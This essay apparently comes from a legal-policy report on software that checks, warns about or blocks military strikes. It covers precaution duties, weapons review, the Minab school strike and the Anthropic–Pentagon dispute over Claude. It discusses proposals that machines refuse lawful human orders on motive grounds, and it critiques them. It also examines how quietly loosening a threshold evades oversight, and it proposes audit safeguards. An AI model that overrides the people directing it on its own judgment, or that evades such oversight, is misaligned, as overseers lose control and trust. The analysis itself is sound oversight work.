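Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that future machines should also refuse some orders. They reason from Article 57 that, because people make mistakes that lead to unlawful attacks, using a machine that could catch those mistakes would be a feasible precaution. They conclude that commanders will have to use such machines and ultimately respect their refusals.

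The proposed machine would have several components, each making one determination independently. It would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality until the attack. It would also look for signs that the order came from a human weakness such as revenge or self-preservation, and would refuse the order if it found any, even if the attack complied with the laws of war. The proposal's most extreme case is a nuclear launch.

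The first half of this argument is persuasive. It doesn't depend on the assumption that future machines will be capable enough to count as conscious at first sight, since a program that compares two sets of coordinates could already be a useful precaution. But a duty to use a checker does not imply a duty to obey it. A commander who takes a refusal seriously, checks the evidence and finds that the machine relied on an outdated map has done what Article 57 requires. The case for treating the refusal as final is strongest when nobody has time to check it and holding fire would have only minor drawbacks.

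Grimal and Pollard compare the refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which automatically lowers the nose if a pilot raises it too far. They acknowledge that authorities grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019 because such a system malfunctioned. That system could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. The comparison therefore supports automatic intervention only when the machine has more than one source of evidence and people can quickly switch it off. A stall is also a physical condition with a measurable cause, unlike excessive civilian harm.

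Software that refused lawful orders because of their motive would go well beyond what the law requires. A commander may bomb an enemy position partly out of anger, and a patrol may fire to save itself, provided the attack follows the other rules. The software would also have to infer the motive from a few words or a tone of voice. An army could adopt this restriction, but Article 57 does not require it.

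National rules about disobedience also differ. According to Grimal and Pollard, American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German soldiers may also disobey orders that violate human dignity or serve no military purpose. A machine built on the German standard would therefore refuse more orders. But a soldier refuses partly because a court might punish obedience, and no court can punish a machine. In law, the machine's refusal is a warning or a block that its owners chose to install. An officer who overrides it is responsible for the attack, as after any other warning.

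### Whether an army must use a checker it owns

If an army owns a checker that finds hospitals the army's staff have missed, and a check takes two seconds, the army would struggle to argue that switching it on was not feasible. Gbele cites in support the Yugoslavia tribunal's report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. According to the report, commanders should set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and ensure that their forces use available technical means to identify targets properly.

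The duty depends on the checker being useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 planned strikes, reviewing 59 warnings took one analyst about 20 hours. That is little time for a campaign that staff have prepared for weeks, but a unit under attack may not have it. A checker with very poor data could make verification worse by taking analysts away from better work. So an army would need to compare its targeting with and without the checker before anyone could say that the law required using it.

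Article 57 does not expressly require an army to buy a checker. Similarly, the law does not generally require an army to buy guided bombs or use them for every strike. But if an army has a guided bomb available and using it would spare civilians with little military disadvantage, the duty to choose feasible means can require its use.

The rule can therefore put a careful army at a disadvantage. An army that buys a checker can feasibly take more precautions than a rival without one, and it leaves more evidence because it creates a record of every warning it ignores. Military lawyers might reasonably advise against the purchase, or the army might buy the checker and set its threshold so high that it almost never warns.

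This effect is probably real but limited. Many armed forces bought guided bombs despite the same problem because they destroyed targets more efficiently. A checker could save weapons, prevent attacks on friendly troops and reassure allies. States could reduce the deterrent by making clear that a warning alone does not show fault, and that investigators will consider how the officer responded. They could also treat a deliberately insensitive threshold as a failure to take precautions, which would make an ineffective checker less attractive.

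### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and does not have to publish it. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s, although it never joined the Protocol.

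A missile with MinAI in its seeker clearly needs a legal review, as does a drone with Arkin's governor, because the software helps to control a weapon. Advisory software is a harder case because it doesn't itself injure anyone. A map that displays hospitals doesn't seem to be a weapon. But a system that selects and ranks targets can determine where the bombs fall, and an army that relies on it for a thousand strikes a day has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

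Gbele notes this debate about Article 36 but relies on Article 57, which applies to each attack whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Its duties begin only when staff plan a strike, which is too late to test the software on thousands of cases. A review before adoption could run those tests and restrict the software to the tasks it performs well.

Armies should review any software whose output can directly influence the choice of target or the decision to attack. The narrower view, that only weapons need review, would leave out the systems that now influence the most attacks, though it is easier to apply and would spare armies from reviewing routine software such as spreadsheets.

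The review would have to examine how people use a checker, because software that only warns or blocks can make an unlawful attack more likely if staff treat its silence as approval, even though it can't launch one itself. Updates also complicate the review. It would have been impractical to repeat a full review for each of the dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike, but a single review before them would have left the new features untested. A state could require a new review whenever a change affects how the software identifies or ranks targets, and a short test for other changes.

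### Whether the Minab strike broke the laws of war

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine the available evidence on whether the strike broke the laws of war. They discuss American accountability separately in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. The separation is useful because the evidence that the United States broke the law is much stronger than the evidence that any particular person committed a crime. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) cautions that this body of law is not suited to giving the public clear legal answers immediately after an attack that kills civilians.

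The clearest breach concerns precautions. The school was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years. *When Intelligence Fails* finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, especially when unclassified satellite images showed the change. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion within two weeks of the strike. Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who argues that because journalists identified the school from public sources, it is hard to believe that the military couldn't.

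The best American reply would be that feasibility should be judged across the whole campaign, since an army may set priorities and no list of thousands of targets will be free of mistakes. But the backlog explains only why staff had not yet checked the site, not why they kept an unchecked building on the list for the first day.

Whether the United States also broke the rule of distinction depends on how the law treats honest mistakes. If the rule is objective, attacking a school is a breach whatever the attacker believed. Under the American version, a reasonable belief would be enough to avoid a breach. *When Intelligence Fails* observes that a sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful. A belief based on a ten-year-old entry that nobody had checked properly probably also fails the American test.

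The same analysis also discusses the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Three missiles reportedly hit the compound in quick succession, and the second struck the prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can receive new instructions in flight, so someone may have been able to divert the later missiles. The duty would apply only if the school's status had become apparent to someone who could act in time, and there is no public evidence that it had. But if planners launched all three missiles with no means of observing the first impact, they may have failed to take precautions earlier.

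### Whether anyone committed a crime

In September 2026, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the mission acknowledging that the United States had not answered its requests for information. Reasonable grounds is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires.

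According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the news site Antiwar.com, the mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. This does not mean that they knew it was a school. The mission called their failure to identify it "beyond mere negligence" and held that they had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly.

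The mission's finding is against a state, but states do not stand trial for war crimes, so a prosecutor would have to identify a person and prove that person's state of mind. The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. An indiscriminate attack, such as shelling a whole town, is usually one that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. At Minab, the missiles seem to have hit exactly the building someone had selected. The mission could answer that choosing a target without checking what it is amounts to not directing the attack at a military objective. However, the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so the argument rests on customary international law.

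Legal commentators disagree about the finding. The Opinio Juris article calls the mission's analysis unconvincing in its title, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Bo had argued in March that the failures were so apparent that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended such an attack or consciously accepted the risk. *When Intelligence Fails*, published in the same period, concluded that an error caused by old database entries falls "well short" of the intent the Rome Statute requires. Amnesty International USA also distinguished an intelligence failure from a reckless attack by forces that knew the school was there, but considered both serious breaches of the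 law.

These early commentaries appeared before CNN reported in July that commanders had approved targets despite automatic warnings about old intelligence. The warnings strengthen the case for recklessness because they suggest commanders knew of a risk. But the warnings reportedly concerned the age of the data, not the presence of children. Suppose 300 old entries carried the same warning and each had an independent 1% chance of describing a civilian site. A commander could reasonably think that any one entry was probably military. But a commander who approved the whole list would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of approving an attack on at least one civilian site, without knowing which.

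Criminal liability normally depends on what the accused knew about the particular attack, which favours the commander. A prosecutor might reply that someone who approves 300 attacks together should answer for the risk of the whole list. This seems a fair standard for recklessness, particularly when a short delay would have allowed staff to check the entries. The overall risk is much less convincing as proof of intent or knowledge under the Rome Statute.

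The analyst's 2019 note about the school also shows how a state's legal responsibility differs from a person's. The United States had the information in one of its own systems, which makes it harder to argue that better verification was not feasible. But a court can't convict a commander because of what an analyst in another office knew, unless someone passed it on to the commander.

Command responsibility faces a similar obstacle. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, superiors are responsible only for crimes their subordinates committed, and if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there may be no such crime. Military commanders meet the article's knowledge test if they should have known of the crime. *When Intelligence Fails* instead applies the test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.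 The CNN account therefore matters more than the paper's analysis suggests.

According to *When Intelligence Fails*, dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended to hit a school. A court-martial could try an officer who negligently failed in a duty to update or verify the entry. The article says the offence covers only uniformed service members, so a civilian analyst might not be chargeable. A trial could also focus on a junior officer who neglected one record, while senior officers who set the campaign's pace escaped scrutiny.

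An international trial is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court would normally need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case, and the United States could veto a referral. The duty to compensate does not depend on a conviction. The UN fact-finding mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

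### What courts and states have yet to decide

The existing rules cover all four cases, but several answers depend on points that no court has decided for warning or blocking software:

- How accurate must a warning be before it creates enough doubt to require another check? A court could set a standard for each kind of target, or ask only whether the officer responded reasonably.
- Is information "available" to a general if it is one of several hundred alerts on a screen that nobody opened? The 2001 judgment suggests that it might be, but it concerned human reports.
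- If a commander approves many targets at once, should a court assess the risk for each attack or for the whole list?
- Does a reasonable mistake caused by badly tested software excuse the state as well as the officer who relied on it?
- Must an army that owns a reliable checker use it for every planned attack, and who has to prove that using it was not feasible?
- Which advisory systems need a review under Article 36, and which updates require a new one?

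States could answer some of these questions without waiting for a trial. They could include their position on machine warnings in their military manuals, or publish the standards they use to review targeting software. The United States could also publish its inquiry into the Minab strike, including what the warnings contained, who saw them, and how long it would have taken to check the site.

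## Who writes the machine's rules and who may change them

The people who write, update or disable a machine's rules share authority over later attacks, even if they work far from the war and never see a target. When two officers override a block, they allow one attack, but changing the rule behind the block can allow every similar attack from then on. The person who changes the rule may not know that any of those attacks took place.

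### From a treaty to a threshold

Suppose a machine checks proposed air strikes for danger to clinics. Its verdicts depend on a chain of decisions by different people.

| Stage | Who usually decides | A change that would affect strikes near a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, jointly | A new protocol requires a longer warning before an attack on a misused clinic |
| National legal view | Government lawyers | Staff must presume that a doubtful building is civilian |
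| Rules of engagement | Headquarters and commanders | The minimum distance from a clinic falls from 500 metres to 200 |
| Code | Programmers, advised by lawyers | The program measures from the clinic's centre instead of its outer wall |
| Threshold | Whoever configures the system | The program needs stronger evidence before it blocks |
| Data | Analysts | Someone deletes the clinic from the no-strike list |
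| Software update | The supplier or military engineers | A new image model recognises fewer red crosses on tents |

The early stages of rule-making are mostly slow and public, while the later ones can be quick and secret. A treaty takes years to negotiate, but an analyst can delete a clinic's record in seconds. Small technical choices also have legal effects. If a clinic is 80 metres long, measuring the limit from its centre instead of its walls can bring it 40 metres closer to the patients.

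A change in a military's legal manual may not reach the software that enforces it. In July 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to say that attackers must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise. The manual had previously denied that customary law contained such a presumption. A program written to check strikes against the old text might keep allowing strikes on unidentified buildings until someone rewrote the code.

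### How a threshold can do the work of an override

Suppose the checker scores each proposed strike from 0 to 100 for the risk that it is unlawful, and blocks any strike that scores 30 or more. Staff propose 1,000 strikes in a month, of which 20 are unlawful. At this threshold, the checker catches 18 of the unlawful strikes and wrongly blocks 49 lawful ones, as in an earlier example. If someone then raises the threshold to 60, the checker catches only 10 unlawful strikes and wrongly blocks 10 lawful ones.

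| Threshold | Unlawful strikes blocked (of 20) | Lawful strikes blocked (of 980) | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Changing the threshold releases 47 strikes, 8 of them unlawful. Releasing the same strikes through overrides in Arkin's design would require two people to act on each one, and military lawyers would receive 47 reports. Changing the threshold requires editing only one number, and the officers who approve the strikes never learn that the machine would have blocked them a month earlier. The new threshold also applies to next month's strikes, whereas an override applies to only one attack.

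There may be good reasons for the change. If the 39 lawful strikes it allowed were against artillery that was shelling a town, the old threshold may have led to more deaths than it prevented. But whoever sets the threshold decides how many unlawful attacks to risk, and should have at least as much authority as the officers who can lift a single block. Arkin's design doesn't ensure this, because its two-person rule for changing prohibitions doesn't cover thresholds.

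### Commander, ministry, supplier or outside body

A commander knows the local situation best and can adjust a setting within minutes. But the block exists partly to restrain that same commander, and a commander tired of requesting overrides could change the threshold instead. An army could let commanders make the machine stricter but not more permissive. This would work for planned air strikes, but a stricter setting on a gun that protects a base could leave people there undefended.

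A defence ministry can run far larger tests than any single unit, and it answers to a government and, in a democracy, to a parliament. It also represents the state, which is responsible for breaches of the laws of war. However, its mistakes affect every unit at once. A minister who wants a faster campaign can loosen the machines' settings across the whole force, and secrecy may prevent parliament from finding out.

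The supplier usually understands the software better than its customers do and may hear about faults from several of them. But nobody elected it, and it has incentives to block too much to avoid a scandal and too little to win another contract.

An outside body, such as a neutral organisation or a panel of inspectors, has no stake in winning the war. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent registry that would link every AI agent, including autonomous weapons, to the identified people or organisations accountable for it. Software would check each action against the law in force at that moment. Blycha and colleagues argue that controls written only by the organisation deploying an agent can limit what the agent has access to but cannot determine what authority it acts under.

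An army is unlikely to let outsiders see its attacks in advance, let alone delay them. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their design. An outside body seems better suited to testing software and certifying data than to controlling settings during a battle. Hinck and colleagues propose digital certificates for protected sites, which would give an outside body this kind of role.

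### The limits Anthropic sought

In 2026, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, went to court over whether a supplier may limit what an army does with its software. Anthropic's language model, Claude, is part of Maven. The question is related to who writes the machine's rules, although the dispute did not concern a machine that blocks unlawful attacks.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions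 but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how the models behaved and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

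These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the terms would not have stopped the attack, although the Pentagon's contractor might have breached its agreement.

### Why the Pentagon refused

Hegseth, the defence secretary, thought a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may conduct. In January 2026, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the clause on 26 February, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On 3 March, he formally designated it a supply-chain risk, which excluded its products from sensitive Pentagon systems.

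Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave further reasons in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a battle, or that the model could contain hidden biases. He also wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

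If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic would have had something close to the power to lift a block. This would be a bad arrangement even for people who support the limits. Nobody should have to wait for a company to respond during a rocket attack, and its executives would not have the intelligence to judge the case. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage terms.

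### The two rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In the first, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in the company's favour on 27 August 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also held that the designation did not fit the law it was based on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

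Her findings about the technology are more useful for the debate about machine blocks. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and to change its behaviour the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

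On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchases that defines risk more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. A company could therefore be a risk even if it acted openly and with good intentions.

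Anthropic told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic work in 2025 despite the company's public campaigning for AI safety, and had acted only when contract negotiations broke down (passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, and that it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that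 Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. Their accounts of the supplier's power are also compatible, because a company that cannot access a deployed model has no control over attacks that use it but can influence attacks that use the next version. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Testing would be a good safeguard for a narrow checker, because testers can test it on thousands of examples of marked and unmarked hospitals. It would be less reliable for a general language model, because nobody can list everything officers might ask it to do.

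On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

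If the ruling survives, it could affect companies that sell legal checkers. Suppose a company supplies a missile with a check for red crosses and insists that only the company may switch the check off. The majority took "deny" to include declining to allow something, so the Pentagon could probably call this company a supply-chain risk too. The company would avoid this problem if the Pentagon ordered the check and controlled the switch. So any block that restrains the US military will probably have to be one the military has chosen.

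### The objection from dependence

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects to outside control on military grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses". An army cannot quickly replace a tool it has built its planning around. The Pentagon's order allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

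The same objection applies to an outside body. An enemy could hack it or pressure the country that hosts it, and its members might disagree just when the army needed an answer. If a government depends on a foreign supplier, the supplier's own government could also forbid the supplier to help.

This is a strong argument against giving outsiders control in real time, but a weaker one against limits that everyone knows in advance. Commanders can plan around a missile that never hits a marked hospital, just as they plan around its range. The uncertainty comes mainly from unexpected changes and having to ask permission. A contract could deal with both by giving the army its own working copy of the software, forbidding the supplier to alter it, and letting the army refuse updates. Based on Judge Lin's findings, the Pentagon already had much of this protection with Claude.

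If an army refuses updates, its checker may fail to recognise new kinds of field hospital. And the people near a target depend entirely on the ministry's restraint if the ministry alone controls the rules.

### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation told a UN meeting that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little judgement, and that judgement "can be implemented through the use of automation".

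On that view, an official who sets a checker's threshold exercises human judgement over every strike the checker later examines. The phrase does not specify which official this should be.

The directive's one rule about stopping fire requires a weapon to end an attack, or ask its operators for further input, if it cannot complete the attack as they intended. The standard is the operators' intent, whether or not it was lawful. A missile that detects an unexpected red cross could abort under this rule, because its operators presumably did not mean to hit a hospital. But if they deliberately ordered an unlawful attack, the rule would not provide a basis for the weapon to abort.

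*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Hegseth's contract clause of January 2026 may matter more for machines that block attacks. Its phrase "any lawful use" seems to allow a checker that blocks only unlawful attacks, but every real checker also blocks some lawful ones. A supplier would therefore probably have to give the Pentagon a way to lift the block.

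### The Geneva conference and the talks between the United States and China

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Halfway through the treaty's November 2026 review conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to prevent a mandate to negotiate such an agreement.

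The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, with the parties agreeing only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, blames Russian objections for this outcome, while the headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

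The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator, so software that only stops human-ordered attacks is outside their main subject. The wording of a future agreement could still affect it. A rule that a person must approve every attack would allow MinAI, but a rule that a person must be able to reverse every machine decision would not, because nobody can reverse MinAI's abort after launch.

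Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. According to a Voice of America report from November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

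Neither government's statement mentions machines that stop an attack, and both are too vague to settle whether a missile may abort by itself. Such an abort would break the agreement if "involved" means that a person must take part at the moment of decision, but not if it is enough for people to write the rule and launch the missile. The second reading seems more sensible, because most governments worry about machines that start attacks.

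### Guarding against quiet changes

An army could require two people to approve any change that makes a checker more permissive, such as a looser threshold, a disabled rule, a new exception or the removal of a site from the no-strike list. One of the two approvers should come from outside the unit that plans the attacks, perhaps a military lawyer who reports to the ministry. In an emergency, one officer could loosen a setting for one place and one hour, after which the old value would return automatically.

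Version records would show what changed. Each approved combination of rules, thresholds and software could have its own number and a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files. Changing even one digit of a threshold would almost certainly produce a different code, so the system could compare codes before each mission and alert staff to any unapproved change. The no-strike list changes too often for this, so it would need its own record of every addition and deletion, including who made it and why. After a bad strike, investigators could rerun the case on the version used that day and on the previous one. If only the previous version would have blocked the strike, they would know which change to examine and who had signed it.

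Before the army installs each update, outside testers could run it on a set of cases they keep secret. Suppose there are 2,000 cases and the update changes the verdict in 14. Average accuracy would shift by at most 0.7 percentage points, which might go unnoticed, but a lawyer could read all 14 cases in an afternoon. The set must include enough cases of each kind. If an update makes the checker miss 5% of the tent hospitals it used to recognise, a test with 10 such hospitals has only about a 40% chance of revealing the fault, while a test with 60 has about a 95% chance.

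Logs should include the score the machine gave to every proposal, the attacks it blocked, and any overrides. In the threshold example, a reviewer would see blocks fall from 67 a month to 20 and could ask why. Someone outside the unit should keep a copy. Keeping these logs need not expose secret operations to the supplier. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the recording feature could not interfere with the model.

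These safeguards would make it much harder for a government to loosen the rules without leaving evidence, which would matter in any later claim that the state had failed to take feasible precautions. They will not stop a government that has decided to loosen the rules, since two officials will usually sign what a minister orders.

### How to find out which arrangement works

Little public evidence exists on who should control a checker's settings, but an exercise could provide some. The organisers would give several headquarters the same checker and the same proposed strikes, including some planted unlawful ones. A different party would control the settings at each headquarters: the commander, the ministry, the supplier or an outside panel. The organisers would then secretly loosen a threshold, delete some hospitals from the data and install a faulty update. They would measure how long each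 headquarters took to notice and how many of the unlawful strikes went ahead before it did.

They should also make some settings too strict and measure how long it takes to correct them. An arrangement that detects a loosened threshold within an hour and takes three days to correct a false block might suit planned strikes on buildings but would be dangerous for air defence. Cutting off the supplier halfway through would test the objection about dependence. The Pentagon could provide real-world evidence on that objection by publishing how long it took to replace Claude in each system and what work slowed down or went wrong.

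Records from actual wars would show how people use their control. If the people who set the thresholds repeatedly loosened them just before an offensive, without new test results to justify the change, they would probably be using them as an override.
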